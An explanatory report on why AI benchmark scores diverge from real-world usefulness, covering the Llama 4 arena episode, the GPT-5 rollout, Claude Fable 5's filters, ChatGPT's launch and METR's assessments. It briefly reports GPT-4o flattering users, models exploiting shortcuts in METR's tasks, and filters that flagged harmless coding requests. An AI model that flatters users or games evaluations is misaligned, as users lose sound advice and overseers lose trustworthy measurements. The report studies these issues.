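Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. The score put Maverick ahead of GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The scale works like chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

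Outside testers then noticed that the model on LMArena was not the one people could download. LMArena said, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was "customized" to appeal to voters. Meta's announcement, which Willison also reproduces, did attribute the score to "an experimental chat version", but a reader could easily have taken that for an early copy of the same model.

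LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version of Meta's Maverick gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena, most of which were much older models. One user posted that it ranked 32nd.

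Meta said it had been experimenting, and LMArena made the main reform by tightening its rules for developers. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This goes beyond inflating a score by reporting the best of many variants, because people couldn't download the model that earned the high score.

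### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. OpenAI promised faster coding, better reasoning and writing, and fewer factual errors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*. The release also included a router, software that chooses which model answers each question. Goldman (2025) attributes much of the user backlash to this router in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

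Many people also missed GPT-4o's manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It also raised the limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode and said that ChatGPT would show which model was answering. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, links the reversal to GPT-5's colder persona.

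Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", as Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports. GPT-5 can be better in most ways and still be worse for the users who complained. Suppose a new model is one point more useful than the old one to 80% of users and three points less useful to the rest. Moving everyone to the new model gives an average gain of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. Keeping both gives an average gain of 0.8 points if each user picks the model that is more useful to them. An evaluation that compares only the two models' averages doesn't show the 0.6 points lost by removing the old one.

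It is harder to say whether these users had lost something useful. Four months earlier, people had complained that GPT-4o was too agreeable, and a user who felt better after talking to it may not have been getting good advice. But users who had built routines around the old model had to relearn what to ask and how far to trust the answers, which takes time even if the new model is better.

### Claude Fable 5's safety filters

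Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that screened requests for dangerous content. Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while the API refused them unless the customer had turned on the same fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the filters complicated testing.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions. Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% with Opus 4.8's answers to 74.92% without them. A customer with ordinary office work could safely ignore the filters, but a biologist who paid for Fable 5 mostly got answers from Opus 4.8.

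Programmers had reason to complain about Fable 5 from July, when Anthropic ended the model's suspension and added a stricter filter against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging and sent them to Opus 4.8. Users received a notice when this happened. Anthropic doesn't say how often it did, so the effect on people's work is unclear.

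Anthropic knew about this drawback and accepted it to release the model sooner. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a more precise biology filter had reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Everyday health questions now mostly reach Fable 5, but professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still goes to the weaker model.

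### Four causes

The cases fall under four main causes, and some have more than one. Each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Cases | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured the quality that mattered | GPT-4o's flattery, GPT-5's manner | Hands-on testing, and new tests for whatever it finds |
| Feedback rewarded the wrong thing | GPT-4o's ratings, Llama 4's votes | Following up users weeks later |
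| The serving system changed | Anthropic's servers, Claude Code, Fable 5's filters | Repeated tests on the live product |
| The developer tested a different model | Llama 4 | Testing the released version |

Better benchmark questions would mainly help when users are disappointed by a quality that the benchmarks didn't measure. They wouldn't have revealed the bug in Claude Code's idle sessions. They would have scored Llama 4's experimental version more accurately, but that was a different model from the one released. Deployment simulation might have revealed GPT-4o's flattery if an auditor had looked for it, but it wouldn't reveal a server fault that the simulation's software didn't reproduce.

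Claude Code's lower reasoning effort doesn't fit the table well. Anthropic's tests correctly predicted a slight loss of quality and a large gain in speed, but the company misjudged which its users cared about more. If the *Times* account of GPT-4o is right, that release was also partly a failure of judgement.

Companies tended to fix obvious faults sooner than less obvious ones. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering update after four days, and Anthropic removed the cause of the stray characters after eight. The intermittent routing fault lasted 30 days, and the lower default effort setting lasted 34.

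### Releases that nobody writes about

Case reports can't show how often models that test well go on to disappoint users. Journalists write about releases that go wrong, and developers have no reason to publish a post-mortem of a model that performed roughly in line with its scores. Estimating the rate would require listing every release over some period, including the small ones, and checking what happened after each.

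OpenAI withdrew one of about five major updates to GPT-4o. Even if those five were a random sample of all such updates, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The sample is also biased, because people counted these updates only after one had failed.

The number of complaints is also a poor guide. The Reddit post about GPT-5 had 10,000 upvotes, equal to about 0.002% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT already had that spring. A release can also have a serious fault without drawing much protest. The Decoder reports that the version of GPT-4o OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had been receiving puzzling emails since March from people having incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

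It is also hard to tell from these cases how much usefulness people lost. Anthropic found that one instruction lowered performance on one evaluation by 3%, but its post-mortem has no estimate of how much longer its customers' work took that spring.

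## Usefulness that testing did not reveal before release

Underestimating a product's usefulness is harder to notice than overestimating it. Developers soon hear about it when a release disappoints people, but if they shelve a product because testers showed little interest, nobody finds out how useful it would have been. OpenAI nearly shelved ChatGPT for this reason in 2022.

### ChatGPT before its release

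OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and InstructGPT, which was better at following instructions, in January 2022. Developers could use both through OpenAI's API. ChatGPT was closely related to InstructGPT, but it had a chat window and some extra training on conversations.

For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said ChatGPT and the earlier models didn't differ much on standard benchmarks. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

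*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that early testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about, so OpenAI turned to expert chatbots for particular professions, which had problems of their own. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody at the company had thought "This is really useful" (quoted in Willison, 2025). After the specialised chatbots failed to catch on with its own staff, OpenAI returned to the general one in November.

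The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the team gave a prototype to about 50 friends and family members. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the team, recalled that about 10% of them used it every day. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that there were about 200 testers and that OpenAI had to pay them. But Schulman told Heaven that beta testers had liked the product, and Fedus said that the private beta had given the team confidence. Both descriptions could be right, since testers may have liked the product but rarely used it.

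The low average also hid a large apparent benefit to a few people. Two of the friends, both company founders, used ChatGPT for 12 to 16 hours a day. Mondal and Bhardwaj warn of a similar problem, in which a good average hides harm to some groups.

### Ten hard questions

The best-known doubt came from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In a July 2025 episode of OpenAI's podcast, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that Sutskever asked the model ten tough questions the night before the launch. Chen recalled that Sutskever found "maybe only" five of the answers acceptable, and that OpenAI still had to decide whether to go ahead. The Verge reported that Schulman had made the final decision about two weeks earlier, so OpenAI may have been hesitating over a decision it had already made.

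Chen told the story more than two years later and described it as famous within the company, so the exact number may be unreliable. Even if it is right, five out of ten is compatible with any true success rate from 19% to 81%.

A more precise score on such questions still wouldn't have predicted much, because most people don't ask a chatbot the questions a chief scientist would use to find its limits. By the earlier time-saving condition, whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on the task. Suppose someone would need 20 minutes to write an awkward email, but only two to request a draft and read it. At that success rate, using the model saves them eight minutes on average. If the same person needs 15 minutes to check the model's answer to a legal question they could have answered themselves in 20, they lose five minutes on average.

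### What the staff had expected

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 as what OpenAI called a "low-key research preview". The Verge reports that most staff guesses of its user numbers were between 10,000 and 50,000. Willison (2023) quotes a report that the highest guess in a betting pool on the first week was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days and 30 million in two months. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said in an August 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast (*Nick Turley*) that the team had planned to study the data after the holidays and then wind the product down.

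Brockman had expected the excitement to come with GPT-4, which finished training that August. He says his "prediction error" was not foreseeing that people would love GPT-3.5, and that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the old one. Chen thinks people who build models get used to the models' abilities too quickly to see them as a newcomer would.

The staff therefore seem to have compared GPT-3.5 with the wrong alternative. Employees with access to GPT-4 gained nothing from GPT-3.5, but most of the public had only a search engine or a blank page. Internal testing in general has this drawback, because the first people to try a model often already have a better one.

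### Why so many people used it

Leike told Heaven in early 2023 that the team didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. Several things had changed at once, and nobody ran an experiment to separate their effects.

One explanation is the chat format. Schulman said that ChatGPT more readily worked out what people meant, and that they could get what they wanted by going back and forth. If each reply has a 50% chance of being acceptable, someone who tries up to three times succeeds 87.5% of the time. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes, but a benchmark that scores only the first reply does not measure any of the gain from later ones. A trial in which people did the same tasks with the old API and with the chat window could have measured that gain.

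The format and free access can't be the whole explanation, because the lukewarm testers had both. The public release also reached far more people. Suppose the trial was accurate and 10% of people who try ChatGPT will use it every day. If 30 million people try it, it will have three million daily users, which would be a remarkable success. The trial may have been roughly right about how likely each person was to use ChatGPT daily, while the staff badly underestimated how many people would try it.

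Free access probably explains much of that reach. Turley points out that GPT-3.5 had been on the API for at least six months, and he thinks anyone could have built something similar to ChatGPT. He considers the decisions to make ChatGPT free and give it a good interface very consequential. Free access lets more people find out what a model can do for them, especially people who start without a particular task in mind. No capability test could have caught this effect, because price doesn't change how well a model does a task.

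People may also have chosen tasks where mistakes are easy to spot. Turley told The Verge that early users were comfortable double-checking answers and knew how to work around the model's limits. A person can quickly tell whether a poem is funny, and can run a short program to see whether it works. But there is little evidence for this explanation, and many people didn't check the answers. For example, The Verge mentions false statements from ChatGPT that ended up in court filings. A better test could have let testers bring their own tasks and measured how long they spent checking the answers.

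The variety of uses was harder to anticipate. Within a day, according to Kahn, people had used ChatGPT to debug code, write a cookie recipe and a *Seinfeld* script, ask medical questions and do homework. A trial with 50 people is too small to reveal such variety. If one person in a thousand has a particular use for a model, the trial has only about a 5% chance of including anyone with that use, but a million users will include about a thousand.

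Some of the surprises involved tasks that OpenAI already knew about. Sam Altman said in Fortune (2023) that summarising articles and long email threads had been far more useful to him than he had expected. Summarising was a standard use of language models, and a benchmark could have measured how well ChatGPT did it, but not how many long emails people would want summarised.

### Claude Code inside Anthropic

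At Anthropic, by contrast, internal use persuaded the company to release Claude Code. Boris Cherny, the engineer who created it, says in Latent Space's *Claude Code* that after joining the company he tried out Claude in different settings through the public API. One experiment ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and commented on the music he was listening to. After he let it run commands and write code, he began using it every day.

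*Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a summary of his account, reports that his first internal post about the tool got two likes. The reaction was very different once people could easily try it. *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025) reports that about 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the day a staff version came out in November 2024, and 50% by the fifth day. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use it. There was still some debate about releasing it, but Cherny says that the chart of daily users was "vertical" for days, and that this growth convinced the team that people outside the company should have it.

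The underlying model was still quite limited. Cherny later wrote that Claude at the end of 2024 had trouble writing terminal commands correctly and worked for only seconds or minutes at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). METR's maintainers would have merged few of the patches from that year's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but an engineer at Anthropic could correct the model, take over halfway or use it only for the easy parts.

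Staff adoption has an advantage over ratings and surveys because staff had to keep choosing the tool over their usual way of working. But it was a poor guide to the public's initial reaction to Claude Code, which came out in February 2025 and was not an immediate hit. Growth first rose sharply in May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic's engineers were unusually good at using language models and used the tool for free, while the average outside user spent about $6 a day.

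The team had also built the product for models that didn't exist yet. Cherny says they wanted something that might become a big product a year or so later, as the models improved. An accurate evaluation of the February version could therefore have underestimated how valuable the product would be by the end of the year.

### Abilities that people found after release

Claude Code made an existing model more useful by giving it new tools. Sometimes a change in the wording of a request is enough.

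*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) gives the classic example. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to school arithmetic problems raised an InstructGPT model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on a problem set called MultiArith, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. The model had no extra training.

The sentence helps because a language model produces its answer one piece at a time, and what it has already written becomes part of its input. Suppose a model is asked how many pens a teacher has left after buying seven boxes of 12 and giving away 30. If it has to answer immediately, it must calculate 54 in one step. If it first writes that 7 × 12 = 84, it only has to subtract 30 from 84.

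Anyone who had tested the model with plain questions would have accurately measured a score of 17.7% and concluded that it was bad at arithmetic. More elicitation could have prevented this mistake, but only if the tester had thought of asking the model to reason in steps. A high score on a sound test shows that the model can do the task. Low scores are weaker evidence, because testers may not yet have found the right way to ask. Developers have since trained models to reason in steps by default, so asking for it matters much less now.

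Note-taking is a more recent example. Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that two years earlier OpenAI would have expected agents to need a very long context (the text a model can take in at once). He said that letting agents write notes in a scratchpad and read them later had gone "unreasonably far" with shorter contexts. This evidence is less clear than the arithmetic result because the models also improved over the same period. GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence that memory matters.

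People also find new uses for an ability that developers know about. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in 2025, Turley expected people to make memes. He says on OpenAI's podcast that he was surprised by how many practical uses they found, such as seeing how a room would look after remodelling or making consistent illustrations for a presentation. A test of image quality could have shown that the generator was good enough for these uses, but not that people would want them.

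### The objection from hindsight

These stories are about successes, and people have little reason to write about a product that tested poorly and then failed. Suppose that 3 of every 100 products with unenthusiastic testers become hits, compared with 30 of every 100 with enthusiastic ones. Testers' reactions would then be a very good guide to success, even though a few products would still become hits after unenthusiastic testing, as ChatGPT did.

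Releasing a flawed model to see what happens doesn't usually lead to a success like ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier demonstration of a chatbot at a Microsoft conference attracted almost no interest. Its plugins, which connected ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services in 2023, "didn't work at all because the models weren't ready", as Brockman says in The Decoder's *OpenAI cofounder envisions "almost no interface" future where nobody learns software anymore*. If he is right, a capability test on realistic tasks might have predicted that failure. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, shortly before ChatGPT's launch because it produced false research.

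Memory may also have distorted these accounts, because the people involved gave them after they knew the outcome, and an unexpected success makes a better story if everyone had doubted it. The accounts disagree about whether the testers were keen and how many users the staff expected. Chen and Turley also use the story to argue for releasing early and learning from users, which is OpenAI's policy.

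High usage also doesn't prove that a model benefits its users. Turley treats continued use of ChatGPT after three months as a sign that people get value from it. Continued use is better evidence than a first visit, but the flattering version of GPT-4o reportedly brought people back more often too. Anthropic's engineers could also have misjudged how much time Claude Code saved them, as the developers in METR's first trial did with their tools, and a chart of daily users wouldn't have revealed the error.

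There is some direct evidence that ChatGPT benefits its users. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time on average, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The researchers chose the tasks, and ChatGPT is unusually good at short pieces of writing, so the result is weak evidence about its other uses. But it shows that a model similar to those already on the API could save people a lot of time on ordinary work.

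The hindsight objection is therefore strong against any claim about how often tests underestimate a product, but much weaker against the claim that they can. ChatGPT scored about the same on standard benchmarks as models that few people outside the industry had heard of, yet it reached a million users in five days. That comparison holds no matter how many other chatbots failed. In the arithmetic result, adding one sentence to the prompt more than quadrupled the same model's score on the same questions. The objection is even weaker against this result, which doesn't depend on popularity or anyone's memory.

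## How developers and outside assessors use evidence from real use

A developer eventually has to let people use a model to learn what they will get out of it. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to successively larger groups and decides at each step whether to continue. What it learns depends on who is in each group, how large the group is and what the developer records.

| Source of feedback | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
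|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Faults that only show up over weeks of real work | Problems of people who aren't AI experts |
| Invited testers | An odd tone or habit that no score covers | Rare faults and unusual uses |
| A/B test | Small average differences between two versions | Delayed effects, and anything nobody recorded |
| Limited preview | Results in customers' own work, with detailed comments | The needs of people who weren't invited |
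| Monitoring after release | Rare faults and new uses | Harm that users don't notice or report |

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose testers run n independent trials and never see a particular fault. If the fault's true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

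After 10,000 clean trials, the fault could therefore still occur in up to 1 in 3,333 conversations. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 3,000 faults a day. To rule out rates above one in a million, testers would need three million clean trials.

The formula holds only if testers recognise the fault whenever it occurs. If they catch only half the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n. The trials must also be independent, which they often aren't in internal use. If 100 employees have 100 clean sessions each, but the fault affects only certain users, such as people who write in Thai, the company has effectively checked 100 people rather than 10,000 independent sessions. Up to 3% of users could still be affected, and even that limit holds only if employees resemble the public.

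Monitoring covers far more sessions. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. If a search of that many independent sessions found no case of a fault, the 95% upper limit on the fault's rate would be about 1 in 133,000 sessions.

Complaints are a slower way to find faults. Suppose a developer sends 1% of its ten million daily conversations to a new version that has a fault in 1 of every 10,000. Ten people a day will run into it. If one in a hundred of them reports it, the developer will get about one complaint every ten days.

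### Why ratings and short A/B tests favour what pleases at once

A/B tests are very good at measuring small differences in common outcomes. If users approve of 70% of rated replies from the old version, a developer needs about 33,000 rated replies from each version to have a good chance of detecting a one-percentage-point improvement. A large service can collect that many ratings quickly.

As the flattering GPT-4o update showed, users rate a response before they know how things turned out. A model version that fills in a tax return at once may get better ratings than one that first asks for two missing receipts, even if the faster version leaves out some income and the user later pays a penalty. Most users probably never give a rating, and those who do may differ from the rest.

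Short tests can also make a good model look bad. Suppose a new version adds 20 minutes a day to a user's work in the first working week, while she relearns how to instruct it, and then saves her 10 minutes a day. The version would fail a five-day A/B test because she loses 100 minutes in the first week, but she would break even at the end of the third week and gain 50 minutes every week after that.

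A developer can reduce both errors by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a few months and recording later outcomes, such as whether programmers kept the model's code or had to ask about the same problem again. This delays the better model for some users, and the developer may have a newer model to release by the end of the test.

### A limited preview and the reports of staff

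In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It gave the model to large technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, and to other organisations that maintain important software, but not to the general public. Anthropic reasoned that the model was good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws to help attackers, and it wanted defenders to find and fix the flaws first.

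A preview like this can show what a model does for security experts in their own systems, but it doesn't predict well what other users will experience. For example, experts looking for flaws can't show how often a safety filter will interrupt an ordinary programmer, which mattered for Claude Fable 5 that summer.

Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview before outside organisations did, and Anthropic reported that it made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examines this figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four hours for every hour they work now, in meetings as well as coding. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

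Even a true fourfold gain in people's productivity wouldn't make research four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. A model by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses, makes progress in AI software proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. If L quadruples and C stays the same, progress is only about 2.1 times as fast.

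Other internal figures need similar care. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day had increased eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results. Its objections included the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including the results of its own tests.

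The 3/n rule shows how little a small survey can establish. If 20 employees all say that a model can't do their job, the model could still do the jobs of up to about 14% of the wider staff.

### METR's tests of public models

In November 2026 METR published two assessments relevant to how useful frontier models are for AI research. One tested publicly available models, and the other drew on private records and interviews at Anthropic.

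Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results, based on a report in *MIT Technology Review*. METR again rated tasks by how long they take people, but added much longer and more open-ended ones.

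Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer than automatically graded coding tasks to a researcher's decisions about what to work on.

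Measuring capabilities has become harder. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's software tasks were nearly too easy for the best models by March. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often guessed how long they would take a person because timing someone for a week or more is expensive.

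Models also exploit more kinds of shortcuts in evaluation tasks. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the attempts and METR discounted successes that relied on such shortcuts.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to combine capability tests with evidence of real-world effects and information from AI companies. METR had an unusual chance to do this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time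 staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR measured the output of Anthropic's research rather than testing how well a model does research tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR didn't try the unreleased models itself. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

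The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not METR's choice of models and assumptions, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

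Including recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. An outsider with only public models could therefore have run every test well and still underestimated how quickly AI was improving inside the company.

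### What caused the speed-up

METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025.

Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below 50%, because METR's figure doesn't account for growth in the computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy them more computing power. Under the formula above, if labour and computing power grow by the same factor, labour provides 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% would put AI's share at about 44%.

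This disagreement is partly about what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the gain too. This matters for policy because Tadepalli's version gives more reason to restrict computing power for research.

Staff estimates were again much higher than the measured result. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two figures needn't conflict, because someone can write code 12 times as fast and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

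### Redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence removed, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

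Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main point. That judgement may well be good, but METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that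 they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident in its August conclusion because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered further improvement.

Internal records can also show that tests overstate what a model does in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

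Naam compares real use with an extrapolation from a general index, not with METR's direct measurements, and the companies may define a task differently. But gaps that large are hard to explain by definitions alone. The gaps are also compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because a model that reliably does only short tasks can greatly speed up research if it does thousands of them under supervision.

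### Anthropic's proposed measurements

While METR was still at work, Anthropic proposed that AI companies regularly publish some internal figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own current figures and said it planned to embed outside evaluators from several organisations.

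Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, gives the company's reasons for its metrics. The share of research done by AI could show when models move from helping people to making the important decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Oversight matters more as agents delegate work to dozens of other agents. Computing power is among the easiest inputs for an outsider to verify.

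None of these figures directly measures usefulness. AI could do 80% of the steps in a research project, but if the other steps take half the time, the project would only go twice as fast even if AI did its share instantly. Outside verification has also already proved difficult. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety, but stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

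Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on it. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing limits on it. One is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and act as helpful assistants. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how useful they are.

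### The dispute over iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing models in steps and using what happens at each step to improve the next. Two witnesses at a US Senate hearing in May 2023 set out much of the disagreement over this approach. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that people should get experience with AI systems while they are still fairly weak, because developers learn from real use what to fix. He thought building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would go badly.

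Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, wanted AI products to go through a safety review before any widespread release, similar to the one for new medicines in the US. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them.

Altman and Marcus agreed more than this suggests. Altman said at the same hearing that the government should license the most capable models, and Marcus, in proposing a power to recall models, assumed that some faults would appear only in use. They disagreed mainly about how much a company should have to show before public use becomes part of testing.

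Defenders of iterative deployment can reply to Marcus that small steps limit how many people a fault reaches. This is a good reply for faults that are common, visible and reversible. If a new version breaks one session in a hundred, a release to a few thousand volunteers will reveal the fault, and the developer can restore the old version the same day. The reply is weaker for rare, serious faults. A fault that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations will take about 100,000 conversations to find, on average, and by then it will already have harmed someone. Withdrawing a version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, stops further harm but doesn't undo a decision that someone made on its advice.

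Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, makes a more general objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people can learn from mistakes only if they survive them, and that a sufficiently capable and misaligned system would not allow a second attempt. Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), an OpenAI essay, partly answers this objection. It defends gradual release but accepts that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, in which case OpenAI would significantly change its plans. The essay leaves open who would decide that this point had come, and on what evidence.

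Defenders also have a strong argument that a rule requiring proof of benefit before release might have kept ChatGPT from the public, because testers gave OpenAI little sign of how popular it would be. Critics can answer that volunteers who know the risks could provide much of the same evidence, but a group of volunteers would probably miss a use that only one person in a million would think of.

By 2026 the dispute also had to cover use that the public never sees, because a model can help build its successor before any outside release. Brinsa argues that oversight then has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. Releasing models to the public in small steps doesn't help oversee this internal use. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and for outside evaluators inside the leading companies, and Altman supported giving evaluators access like an employee's.

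### What laws would need tests to show

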